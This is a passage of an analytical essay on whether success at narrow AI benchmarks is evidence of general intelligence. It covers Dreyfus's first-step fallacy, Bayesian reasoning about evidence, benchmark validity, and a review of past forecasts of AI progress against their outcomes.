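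Wang Xingxing has proposed a threshold that a robot would meet by completing about 80% of the everyday tasks someone gives it, in speech or text, in an unfamiliar place. Wozniak's coffee test is one such task. At the restaurant contest, robots found a cup, worked the controls of a drinks machine and carried the drink to a counter, using many of the movements needed to make coffee. But their teams knew beforehand what would be in the room, whereas in a stranger's kitchen the robot would first have to find the cups.

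## When is success at a narrow task evidence of general intelligence?

Stanley crossed a desert and RoBERTa roughly matched people on the Winograd schemas, but neither system could do the other's task. Researchers debated what such successes prove long before either system existed, and the best-known objection to counting them as evidence of general intelligence came from early work on machine translation.

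### The first-step fallacy

In *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation* (1959), the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that researchers could not achieve their goal of fully automatic, high-quality translation. He thought their reluctance to give up this "pet idea" was one reason nobody had set up centres where computers would do part of the work and save human translators time.

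In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus extended the argument to the rest of AI. He quoted Bar-Hillel's account of why machine translation researchers became optimistic. They solved many problems in the first year, and many came to feel that a working system was close. But the problems they had solved were the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard. Dreyfus found the same early success and later stagnation in game playing and problem solving.

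A well-known AI anthology had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flying to the moon. He also compared AI researchers to alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what seemed to be dirt and then spent several hundred years failing to turn lead into gold. People eventually made gold from lead, but only after giving up alchemy and learning about the atomic nucleus.

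*What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972) credited Bar-Hillel with naming the "fallacy of the successful first step". One of the book's examples was STUDENT, Daniel Bobrow's program for solving algebra problems written in English. STUDENT cut sentences at words such as "times" and "equals", treated the pieces as unknown quantities and tried to solve the resulting equations. It therefore parsed "the number of times I went to the movies" as "number of" multiplied by "I went to the movies". Bobrow still called STUDENT a first step toward communicating with computers in natural language, and Minsky wrote that it "understands English".

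Bar-Hillel thought researchers underestimated how far they had to go, because getting a computer to do something a little is a much smaller step than getting it to do the same thing well. Dreyfus thought they might also be heading in the wrong direction. A step counts as progress only if there is reason to believe that more steps of that kind would reach the goal.

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) revived the argument and applied it to deep learning. The first of the four fallacies she identifies behind overconfident forecasts is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. People had described Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 as steps toward much more general AI. Like Dreyfus, Mitchell thought the obstacle on this supposed continuum was common sense.

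### Replies to the objection

Dreyfus drew conclusions from early failures as quickly as his opponents did from early successes. In 1965 he pointed out that no program could play even amateur chess. He thought good players relied on a global awareness of the board, which programs could not replace by counting out moves, but in 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion largely by that method.

Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, made fun of another of Dreyfus's arguments, that nobody could reasonably expect a computer-controlled arm to move fast enough to play ping-pong. A Sony robot has since beaten professional players. Papert considered it especially insidious to settle questions about machines by introspection. Even if thinking doesn't feel like computing, that is weak evidence about what a computer can do.

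These examples discredit Dreyfus's forecasts more than his argument that it is a fallacy to treat success at a narrow task as progress toward general intelligence. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion without being any closer to general intelligence.

Work on narrow tasks sometimes produces methods that are useful elsewhere. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's large language models. They developed it for machine translation and also tested it on parsing sentences from the Penn Treebank. Work on a component can therefore contribute a great deal to general systems, even if the component's score is a poor measure of how close those systems are.

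Text prediction is the most important counterexample. For decades it was a component of speech recognisers, which used estimates of the next word to choose between words that sound alike. It looked at least as narrow as parsing. But people write about nearly everything, so a network predicts text better if it learns facts and patterns of argument as well as grammar. Networks trained this way now answer questions, parse sentences, transcribe speech and help control robots. Of Mitchell's three examples, GPT-3 did turn out to be a step toward much broader ability, though it is unclear how far this approach can go.

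All this is easier to see in hindsight. Chinook's table of checkers endgames and Stanley's steering rule were also part of impressive successes, and neither became a general method. It is still a logical fallacy to conclude that a system is general because it passed one test that a general system would pass, since it may have used a method that works only on that test. But success can still be evidence of generality, and it is more productive to debate how strong that evidence is.

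### How far a result should change a belief

A result favours a hypothesis only as far as it is likelier if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Take the hypothesis that general methods are advancing, meaning methods that work on many tasks without anyone rebuilding them for each. The alternative is that engineers are only getting better at particular tasks. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives:

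odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(result if general methods are advancing) / P(result if they are not)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that general methods are advancing starts with odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Suppose a parser sets a record, which had a 90% chance of happening if general methods are advancing and a 72% chance if they are not. The ratio is 1.25, so the odds rise to about 0.31 and the probability to about 24%. Suppose instead that one system does well on a dozen unfamiliar tasks, which had a 50% chance of happening if general methods are advancing and a 10% chance if they are not. The ratio is 5, so the odds rise to 1.25 and the probability to about 56%.

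Nobody has measured these probabilities, but the calculation shows why an impressive result can be poor evidence. If a feat had a 1% chance either way, it would be impressive, but the ratio would still be 1. The robots that outran Usain Bolt are close to this case, since better motors explain their times about as well as better general methods would.

In these terms, Dreyfus put the ratio for STUDENT at about 1, or lower, since he suspected such steps led in the opposite direction. Minsky evidently thought it was much higher. They also began with very different odds, so they could have agreed about the ratio and still disagreed about the prospects for AI.

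Weak evidence can add up if it is independent. Ten unrelated results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.25, would multiply the odds by about nine and raise a probability of 20% to about 70%. Ten successive records on the Penn Treebank would count for far less, because parsers that learn from the same sentences tend to improve for the same reasons. After the first few records, another is almost equally likely whether or not general methods are advancing.

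Failure at a fairly easy test can be more informative than success. In the parser example, the chance of no record was 10% if general methods are advancing and 28% if they are not. A year without a record would therefore lower the belief that they are advancing from 20% to about 8%, a larger change than the record produced. This is a reason to take household robots' trouble with laundry seriously, since folding a shirt is easy for most adults.

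### What makes a result stronger evidence

Success at a narrow task is stronger evidence of general intelligence when it would be hard to achieve by engineering for that task alone. Using unfamiliar tasks helps most directly. In *Measuring AGI*, a talk on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, Kamradt (2025) considered how much it proves when a language model finishes a Pokémon game. Pokémon is famous, and a model's training data probably includes a good deal about it. ARC-AGI-3 instead uses games that nobody has seen before. A system has to discover the rules by playing, and the organisers compare how efficiently it learns with how efficiently people do. In robotics, π0.5's performance in homes outside its training data is better evidence of generality than a high score in a room where the team had practised.

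Success is also weaker evidence the more the developers tuned the system to the test. RoBERTa was fine-tuned on problems similar to the Winograd schemas, and GPT-3 nearly matched its score on the schemas without that fine-tuning. GPT-3's result is much stronger evidence about general methods, because a system that could only solve pronoun problems could have matched RoBERTa's score but would have been useless for nearly everything else GPT-3 did.

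A single system that does many tasks is better evidence of general intelligence than many systems that do one each. Researchers could win a dozen contests with a dozen programs and still have only Minsky's "collections of dumb specialists". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) poses the same dilemma as a choice between an agent that excels at one problem and one that is good at a wide range. Galbot's three victories with one kind of model are therefore better evidence than three victories by separate systems would be, although its robots practised for the events.

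*Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) offers a practical way to tell narrow systems from general ones. If the context or the desired behaviour changes slightly, a narrow system typically needs a person to reprogram or reconfigure it. The vehicles in DARPA's races fit this description, because the teams had to write software for traffic, junctions and parking when DARPA moved the race from the desert to a town.

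A system that needs little data for a new task gives stronger evidence of general intelligence than one that needs a lot. Supervised parsers learn from thousands of annotated sentences, whereas Gemini nearly matched them on the Arabic dialects with at most ten worked examples in each prompt. Most of the knowledge it used for parsing must have come from its earlier training, which nobody had designed for that treebank.

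### Skill, and efficiency at acquiring it

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill, rather than skill itself. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, developers can make a system almost arbitrarily skilled at a task, so a high score alone need not reflect much intelligence. If two systems reach the same skill at the same tasks, the more intelligent one is the one that started with less knowledge or needed less practice.

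Chollet gives a full mathematical definition. Leaving out several refinements, each task contributes roughly:

skill reached × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalising is harder the more the test situations differ from those the system has already encountered. Prior knowledge includes whatever the designers built in, such as Stanley's rule for spotting obstacles. Experience includes the hours a team spends collecting data in a replica apartment. A robot that folds shirts after a week of practice in the test room may be as skilled as one that has never seen the room, but it would score much lower on this measure.

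Large language models are hard to place on this scale because they have had an enormous amount of experience, little of it specific to any one task. Suppose a specialised system needs 1,000 units of data for each task, while a general one needs 100,000 units once and then 10 for each task. The general system needs 100 times as much data for a single task, but it needs less in total beyond about 100 tasks, and roughly a ninth as much for 1,000 tasks. Whether the general system counts as an efficient learner depends on how many tasks one includes, which is why Chollet ties the measure to a stated range of tasks.

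*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that a notion as broad as intelligence can be reduced to efficiency or any other single quantity, though it agrees that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects to how Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks measure that efficiency. Their puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard to solve by memorisation, but they may mostly measure aptitude for that kind of abstract puzzle. If so, developers could make a system good at unfamiliar puzzles without making it good at unfamiliar tasks in general.

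### Scores that measure something else

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is taken to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that can't be observed directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, describes several ways to check it. The test should look like a reasonable measure of the ability, cover all its important aspects, and produce results that agree more with those of tests for similar abilities than with those of tests for different ones. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), the review found that over half the benchmarks had a contested definition of what they measured or none, and that slightly under half came with no justification or evidence that they measured it.

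Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked the validity of 56 benchmarks by comparing how they ranked 53 models. One benchmark, BBQ, asks questions about people from different social groups and is supposed to measure bias, but its accuracy rankings were more similar to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. This may be because a model has to read carefully to notice when a question does not give enough information to answer it. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result for a new commercial model, so even when a model scores well, its bias may be largely unmeasured.

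A benchmark's name can hide how narrow the test is. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized researchers who called the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested that they call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Mitchell applies this criticism to benchmarks with names like the General Language Understanding Evaluation. When systems beat the human scores on such tests, the press reported that computers were getting better than people at reading, although the tests covered only very limited versions of that skill.

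A test that is valid for people may be a poor test for machines. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes a remark by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that lawyers do not spend all day answering bar exam questions. A person who passes the exam can usually also interview a client and notice a missing document. Examiners can leave those abilities untested because people who have the tested abilities tend to have them too, but a machine may have only the tested ones. Similarly, the sprinting robots could run the race but could not stop after the finish.

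A shortcut is a pattern that leads to the right answer without the ability the test is supposed to require. A program that used word association on the 37 Winograd sentences that word association can solve, and guessed on the other 236, would average about 57%. A rule-based system scored almost exactly that in 2018, so its score was hardly any evidence of common sense. GPT-3's 88.3% was far too high for this shortcut to explain, though subtler ones may have contributed.

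Leakage happens when test questions or their answers get into the training data. Lebryk and colleagues silenced numbers in audiobook recordings, and speech recognisers still wrote down 30–40% of them, probably because the original recordings or the text of the books had been in their training data.

Shortcuts and leaked answers weaken the evidence because they make a system without general methods more likely to succeed. In the example with a dozen tasks, such a system had a 10% chance of success. If leaked answers raised that to 40% and the chance for a system with general methods stayed at 50%, the ratio would fall from 5 to 1.25. Strong performance on a dozen tasks would then be no better evidence than the parser's record.

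### Rohrer's seven criteria

Brandon Rohrer, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, tried to list what a good test of general intelligence would need. Rohrer (2010), in *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark*, proposed seven criteria and invited others to improve on them:

- **Fitness**: success solves the right problem. A company that judged itself only by its number of injuries could get a perfect score by having nobody work.
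- **Breadth**: success requires solving many kinds of problem. Human-level performance at chess or medical diagnosis had not carried over to other tasks.
- **Specificity**: the result is a quantity, which allows finer comparisons than a pass or fail.
- **Low cost**: running the test does not take too much money, time or equipment.
- **Simplicity**: someone with a high-school education can understand the goal.
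- **Range**: the test gives meaningful results for both primitive and very advanced systems.
- **Task focus**: the score depends on performance, whatever method the system uses.

*Accelerating progress in Artificial General Intelligence* (Rohrer, 2011) applied the same criteria to systems that interact with the natural world. The 2010 paper mentions RoboCup and the DARPA races as existing benchmarks but does not rate them. The ratings below are judgements based on each benchmark's results and rules.

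| Criterion | Parsing | Speech recognition | Vehicle races | RoboCup soccer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Poor: rewards one notation for grammar | Partial: transcripts are useful but may need little understanding | Partial: perception and action have to work together | Partial: adds teamwork and opponents |
| Breadth | Poor: one step of language processing | Poor: many voices and topics, one job | Poor: several abilities, one activity | Partial: more abilities, still one game |
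| Specificity | Good: F1, UAS and LAS | Good: word error rate | Partial: distance and time, from a single run | Partial: goals depend on the opponent |
| Low cost | Good, once people have annotated the sentences | Good, once people have transcribed the audio | Poor: vehicles, a course and safety staff | Poor for robots, good in simulation |
| Simplicity | Poor: needs a lesson in grammar | Good: errors per word | Good: finish first | Good: score more goals |
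| Range | Partial: annotators' disagreements limit the top scores | Partial: errors in the transcripts do the same | Partial: separates early failures, but little room above a fast finish | Good: from robots that fall over to World Cup winners |
| Task focus | Partial: any method, but one output format | Good: any method | Good: almost any vehicle that drives itself | Partial: rules restrict bodies and sensors |

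Some of these ratings are debatable. Speech recognition would deserve a better mark for fitness if Pierce had been right about the intelligence it requires. RoboCup's good mark for range depends on the organisers continuing to make the game harder.

The two language benchmarks do well on specificity and cost, which explains much of their popularity with researchers, but neither makes a high score better evidence of general intelligence. Fitness and breadth matter most for that, and no benchmark in the table does well on either. As Rohrer noticed, people neglect breadth because narrowing a task and building in specialised knowledge produces more eye-catching results, which attract funding.

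Task focus conflicts with Chollet's approach. Rohrer wanted to reward systems purely on demonstrated performance, so that no school of AI had an advantage, while Chollet's measure also accounts for the knowledge and practice behind that performance. Rohrer recognised this difficulty and described a common feeling among AGI researchers that reaching breadth through extensive hand-built knowledge was a kind of cheating. Organisers could satisfy both approaches by ranking systems on performance alone and publishing details of each team's preparation next to its score. For the household contest in Beijing, the hours each robot had practised in the test setting would be at least as informative as its points.

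## What was forecast from these results, and what happened?

None of these benchmarks rates well for breadth, but people used them, or impressions formed from them, to forecast how soon machines would match humans. Enough time has passed to check several forecasts. On the whole, the forecasters underestimated progress in language and mathematics and overestimated progress in robot hands.

### Davis's component scores

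The clearest case is *The Singularity and the State of the Art in Artificial Intelligence* (Davis, 2013), an essay by the computer scientist who wrote most of the Winograd schemas. Davis considered whether machines far more intelligent than people were coming, judging by how well programs did basic cognitive tasks. He wrote the essay in May 2012, and a journal published it in 2014.

His evidence came from leading conference papers of 2010 and 2011. One program decided whether two phrases in a text referred to the same thing. Its results ranged from 40% recall and 50% precision (an F1 of about 44%) to 82% recall and 90% precision (an F1 of about 86%), depending on the text and the kind of phrase. Another program looked for 33 types of event in news articles. Its F1 was 56.9% for the words that signal an event, 43.8% for the participants and 39.0% for their roles. A vision program that sorted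 photographs of birds into categories such as ducks and owls had about 40% precision.

Davis said people do such tasks easily, with essentially 100% accuracy. He thought programs usually reached a plateau well below that. At that point, raising a score from 60% to 62% took months of work and was worth reporting. He thought it unreasonable even to try anything more open-ended, such as reading a short story and answering questions about it.

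He concluded cautiously that there was little reason to believe the limitations would last another couple of decades, but even less reason to believe that they would end sooner. He compared human-level AI to fusion reactors, as a gamble that could bring large benefits. He said that conceptual breakthroughs might transform the field, but that he could not estimate how likely they were. Without one, he thought it very unlikely that more computing power, more data and gradual improvements would change much.

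His forecast seems to have been wrong about language. GPT-3 appeared eight years after he wrote it and ChatGPT ten years after, and he later quoted his own claim about plateaus and added "Oh well." The transformer, from 2017, was a new design and so arguably fits the exception he allowed. But predicting the next word was an old idea, and computing power and data, which he had expected to fall short, did much to turn it into a general method.

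The plateau has held up reasonably well in one of his own examples, coreference. The best system in the 2026 contest scored 77.1, still far from 100, although the contest used different data and a different metric. Yet language models can discuss a short story at length. If coreference is anything like parsing, where trained annotators often disagree, his figure of 100% for people was too high.

### Six questions for a machine

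The essay also contains six sample questions, which have aged differently from the scores. Three concern astronomy and three concern milk:

- When is the next sunrise over Aristarchus, a crater on the moon? (It depends on the date, but there is one about every 29.5 days.)
- Seen from near Polaris, which is brighter, the sun or Sirius? (Sirius. Both are about equally far away, and Sirius gives off about 25 times as much light.)
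- Is there ever a lunar eclipse one day and a solar eclipse the next? (No. One needs a full moon and the other a new moon, about two weeks apart.)
- If someone can see through a milk bottle, is it full or empty? (Empty.)
- If milk from a bottle makes a pitcher overflow, which is bigger? (The bottle.)
- Can someone who spilled bleach in a glass of milk drink the milk and leave the bleach? (No.)

Wolfram Alpha, a program that answers factual questions by calculation, could work out how far Jupiter was from Mars on a given day in 1604. It also had the data and formulas needed for the astronomy questions, but could not combine them. Davis thought its developers could take a few hours to make it answer questions like those about the sunrise and the brightness of stars, though there would still be endless others. The eclipse question is about all times rather than one, and he thought extending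 the program to questions of that kind would probably be impossible in practice. He doubted that a machine without this sort of understanding could do science at all.

When he returned to the eclipse question in the GPT-3 era, he still thought a language model was unlikely to get it right, because probably nobody had written down the answer in a form the model could match, and such models were bad at negation and at words like "ever". He suggested variants that people had even less reason to write about, such as whether the sun ever sets two hours after it rises.

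The evidence at the time supported Davis. In August 2020, he and the psychologist Gary Marcus ran 157 tests of common sense on GPT-3. They reported 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers (Davis and Marcus, 2022, *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*).

Three years later, Davis and Aaronson (2023), in *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, tested GPT-4 on 105 new problems in science and mathematics. GPT-4 could now use Wolfram Alpha, which had failed the original questions, and a tool for running code. The tools helped considerably, though GPT-4 often had trouble giving them a problem in a useful form. It used neither on the eclipse problems. In one of these, an astronaut on the moon looks towards the earth during a total lunar eclipse, and would see the earth's night side covering the sun.

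Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists an October 2024 follow-up with o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length. The model did much better but still had trouble with spatial reasoning. The problems and answers had been online for a year by then, although Davis doubted that this had helped much.

All these models are now old. The models of late 2026 help to prove famous conjectures, so they should be able to answer the six original questions. The one about sunrise requires only a date and a tool for the calculation. But correct answers would now be weak evidence, because the questions have been public for more than a decade. New variants would be a better test, and he has kept writing them.

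### Hanson's poll of the subfields

The economist Robin Hanson, who had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, asked experts about progress instead of looking at scores as Davis did. *AI Progress Estimate* reports the answers he collected from about 15 experts between 2012 and 2017, mostly in conversation at conferences. He asked what share of the distance to human-level ability their subfield had covered in the past 20 years. They had to define the subfield as people had 20 years earlier, so that they could not pick only the areas that had since done well.

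If progress continues at the same pace, the time remaining is:

years left = 20 / share covered − 20

The table applies this to five answers from the *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), a list that AI Impacts, a forecasting research group, kept up to date.

| Expert and year | Subfield | Covered in 20 years | Years left at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
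| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | 180 |
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| Jeff Legault, 2016 | Robotics | 5% | 380 |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |

Hanson inferred that human-level AI was probably at least one century away, and perhaps many. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* later gave a median of 372 years from 2020.

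This was badly wrong for language. Cardie's estimate had implied another 80 years of work, but GPT-4 could answer questions on almost any subject ten years after the estimate. One reason is that the calculation assumes a constant pace, while Kautz had noticed progress accelerating over the previous five years. If a field covers 10% in 20 years and its pace then doubles every five years, it will cover the other 90% in about 23 years instead of 180.

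In another survey, in 2016, machine-learning researchers answered a similar question about the time since they had entered their own subfield. The answers implied a median of 142 years to go among those with at least 20 years' experience, and 24 among those with under ten. If the pace were constant, career length should make no difference, so the gap is a reason for caution. AI Impacts suggests that most of the progress was recent, or that newcomers overrated it. Chance may also have contributed, since only eight respondents had at least 20 years' experience.

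The other mistake was to assume that researchers would have to solve each subfield's problems separately. Language models advanced translation, question answering and summarisation together, and often avoided problems that researchers in older subfields had worked on, such as how to write down knowledge in logical form. Hanson's rule about old definitions was a sensible guard against hindsight, but it could not account for a method that made the old divisions matter less.

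Dollar's answer about grasping seems to have held up much better. The figure of 1,980 years shouldn't be taken literally, and he did report that progress was accelerating. But a robot hand that can handle any object in an unfamiliar kitchen is still a long way off.

### What researchers expected in 2016

In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked researchers directly when AI would reach 32 milestones (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The 352 who replied had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. A random subset of them was asked about each milestone, which counted as reached once it was "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

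Two of the milestones match benchmarks from earlier sections. The first was to match a typical person at transcribing speech in different accents against background noise. The combined forecast of 33 people gave this an even chance within 7.8 years, or by early 2024. The second was to beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres of city streets with a two-legged robot. The combined forecast of 28 people gave this an even chance within 11.8 years, or by early 2028.

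Reviewers of the survey give other dates. For both milestones, Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives 2026 and Levermore (2023) gives ten years. Levermore took the median reply to one version of the question, while Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves from two versions.

Both reviewers judged that machines had met the speech milestone by early 2023, and Alexander dated it to 2022. That is plausible, since a typical human is easier to match than a professional transcriber. The forecast was probably about right or put the milestone a year or two too late, but the recent tests on accents and noise lack the human scores needed to confirm this.

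The running milestone is easier to check. The robot that won Beijing's half-marathon in April 2026 averaged about 11:57 for every 5 kilometres, and no human has run 5 kilometres in under 12:30. The half-marathon is a different race from the one in the forecast, but a robot that can hold this pace for 21 kilometres could surely hold it for five. The 2016 forecast was therefore about two years too late. A second survey, in 2022, gave an even later date of 2032. That still looked reasonable in April 2025, because the fastest robot in the previous half-marathon had taken over 35 minutes for each 5 kilometres.

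At first sight, the 2016 panel did fairly well across the 32 milestones. Levermore judged that ten had happened by February 2023, and the panel's answers had implied about nine. The panel's Brier score was 0.21. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of each event and its outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), so zero is perfect and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. The score would have been worse if the panel had expected everything 1.5 times sooner or 1.5 times later.

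The panel's score is less impressive than it sounds, because giving every milestone a 31% chance, the share that actually happened, would also have scored about 0.21. Nobody could have known that share beforehand, and Levermore's rounding made the panel's forecasts somewhat less accurate. Still, the score came more from predicting the right amount of progress than from predicting which areas would progress. Levermore found that text and coding had advanced faster than expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

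The 2022 panel did much worse. By Alexander's count, nine milestones had happened or soon would, and the panel's dates for all nine were too late. It expected a computer to play poker at championship level in 2027, though one had done so in 2019. It expected five milestones to take four to ten years, but ChatGPT met them three months after the survey. Alexander suspects that many respondents had no model of progress and named a number of years that sounded right for a hard problem, a habit that would have looked prescient in 2016.

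The largest errors were in mathematics. The 2016 panel expected machines to prove theorems worthy of the top journals in 43.4 years, or about 2059. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked a larger group when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The group's answer was 27 years, or about 2050. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems.

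Laundry folding showed the opposite pattern. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected a robot to fold clothes as well and as fast as a typical shop employee in 5.6 years, or by early 2022. Robots do fold clothes now, but the household contest in Beijing did not compare them with shop staff, and most teams there still chose to use a human operator. Respondents had ranked folding as the easiest of these tasks and research mathematics as the hardest. That roughly matches how hard people find them, but Moravec had argued that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines.

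### Brooks's dated predictions

Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. Brooks (2022) recalls in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* that he wrote them in response to what he saw as immense hype. Most give a date before which something will not happen.

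Brooks's predictions have scored well. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he says he was a little too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 had found him very pessimistic. In the summer of 2026, he judged several more predictions before their deadlines in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He had predicted that there would be no robot before 2028 that could help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing, and no deployed robots that carry a parcel from a van to inside the front door. He says he has seen no reliable demonstration of either.

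However, "no earlier than" predictions are easy to get right. If robots start to wash elderly people in 2060, "not before 2028" will still be correct. Such a date is useful against someone who promises the robots next year, but it is not an estimate of when they will arrive. Brooks gave a latest date for far fewer events, and he thinks one of these predictions, that part of a major city would ban human drivers by 2031, is in grave danger of being wrong.

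Brooks's forecasts about driverless taxis are harder to grade. He said they would not operate in ten major US cities before 2025, or in 50 of the 100 biggest before 2028. The first forecast was correct, and the second looks likely to be, since Waymo was in 14 cities in September 2026. But he also said no service would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even within a limited area, before 2032. Waymo's passengers already choose where they want to go within its service area, though the car may stop a short walk away.

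Brooks puts such cases in a category he calls "hemming and hawing". He argues that companies had promised cars that drive themselves, while Waymo relies on people in the background. Some answer passengers' calls, some give instructions to a car that cannot work out how to proceed, and some earn about $20 for closing a door that a passenger left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, cars at dark traffic lights sent so many requests for help that a backlog formed and stationary cars blocked junctions.

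He has a point, but a car that stops for remote help about once every 206 miles is much closer to what he ruled out than to an ordinary taxi. He accepts remote help when he counts cities, where it makes his prediction harder to satisfy, and cites it to explain why other predictions still stand. An independent judge would probably call the 2032 date too late.

His record on software is weaker. Brooks takes credit for predicting that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He identifies it as LLMs, which he admits he did not foresee, but LLMs are themselves a form of deep learning. In a 2018 essay, *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, he was "supremely confident" that no AI program would meet the requirements for a degree at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for more than fifty years. He pointed out that a program had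 already beaten MIT's first-year students at calculus in 1961, and little had followed from it. Eight years after the essay, AI systems prove theorems that had defeated professional mathematicians, though the degree also requires laboratory courses and a swimming test, which would still be a problem.

### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Basis | Outcome by late 2026 | Direction of error |
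|---|---|---|---|
| Davis, 2012: no radical change in language or vision without a conceptual breakthrough | Component scores | Broad language ability within about ten years | Too pessimistic on language |
| Hanson, 2012–2017: at least a century to human level | Experts' sense of distance covered | Language far ahead of that pace, grasping still slow | Too pessimistic on language, open on robots |
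| Grace and colleagues, 2016: accented, noisy speech by 2024 | Researchers' judgement | Probably met around 2022 | Small, towards pessimism |
| The same survey: 5 km race by 2028 | Researchers' judgement | Robot held a winning pace in April 2026 | Two years too pessimistic |
| The same survey: folding laundry by 2022 | Researchers' judgement | No demonstrated match for shop staff | At least four years too optimistic |
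| Grace and colleagues, 2023: famous open problem by 2050 | Researchers' judgement | Riemann hypothesis proved with AI in 2026 | Over 20 years too pessimistic |
| Brooks, 2018: no taxis with arbitrary stops before 2032 | Past speed of deployment | Waymo offers nearly this, with remote help | Too pessimistic, unless remote help disqualifies it |
| Brooks, 2018: no robots for several kinds of elderly care before 2028 | Past speed of deployment | No reliable demonstration | None so far |
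| Brooks, 2018: no MIT degree for over fifty years | Narrow successes that led nowhere | Research-level mathematics within eight years | Probably far too pessimistic |

### Would better benchmarks have helped?

Davis's main error was to assume that a machine would need to master tasks such as resolving references one by one before it could understand text. The scores may have made programs look further behind people than they were in 2012, but even with exact measurements, he would have found a large gap and drawn the same conclusion.

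Better measurements would have helped Hanson somewhat more. Nobody can observe whether a field is 5% of the way to human-level analogy, but yearly scores might have shown which fields were speeding up. They would not have shown that one method was about to advance many subfields together.

Without a human score for comparison, people can still argue about whether the speech forecast was early or late.

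The outcome of the running forecast was easy to measure, and the error was fairly small, but the race would be a misleading sign of progress in robotics generally. In 2016, researchers expected robots to fold laundry six years before they outran people, but robots outran people first. A forecaster who relied on that expected order and saw only the winning times would have wrongly concluded that robots had been able to fold laundry for years.

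Brooks mostly ignored scores and relied on his experience of how slowly hardware reaches customers. In 2017 his company was still selling a two-fingered gripper with the same basic design as one he had programmed in 1977. That slow change was a good guide to progress in robot hands but a poor guide to when a program could complete a degree course, most of which it can attempt without any hardware of its own. He was right that a program beating students at calculus in 1961 did not show that machines would soon earn degrees. But that only made the 1961 result useless as evidence of progress, and he treated the result as a reason to expect another fifty years.

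## Do abilities rise together, and do broader tests measure generality better?

Forecasters who extrapolated from a single benchmark assumed that gains on it would come with gains elsewhere. This is a fair assumption for people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, which he explained by a general factor of intelligence he called g. Researchers have since looked for a similar factor in language models.

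### Finding a general factor

Factor analysis takes a table of test scores and looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain why some columns rise and fall together. The scores in this example are invented:

| System | Reading | Mathematics | Coding | Folding laundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 45 | 15 |
| C | 60 | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| D | 70 | 65 | 55 | 15 |
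| E | 80 | 70 | 90 | 30 |

The correlation between any two of the first three tests is at least 0.90, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Laundry has a correlation of 0 with reading and slightly below 0 with the other two. Once all the tests are on a common scale, factor analysis treats each score as:

score = loading × general factor + a part specific to that test

A test's loading measures how closely the test follows the factor, and the loading's square is the share of the test's variation that the factor explains. In this example, one factor explains about 94% of the variation in the first three tests and almost none of the variation in laundry. A system's reading score therefore predicts its coding score well but doesn't help predict its laundry score.

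### What happens with real language models

Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied this method to 29 models and 27 tasks. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56, according to a later summary in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension explained 33% of the variation the tasks had in common, more than either of the other factors, and models that were good at it tended to be good at the other two.

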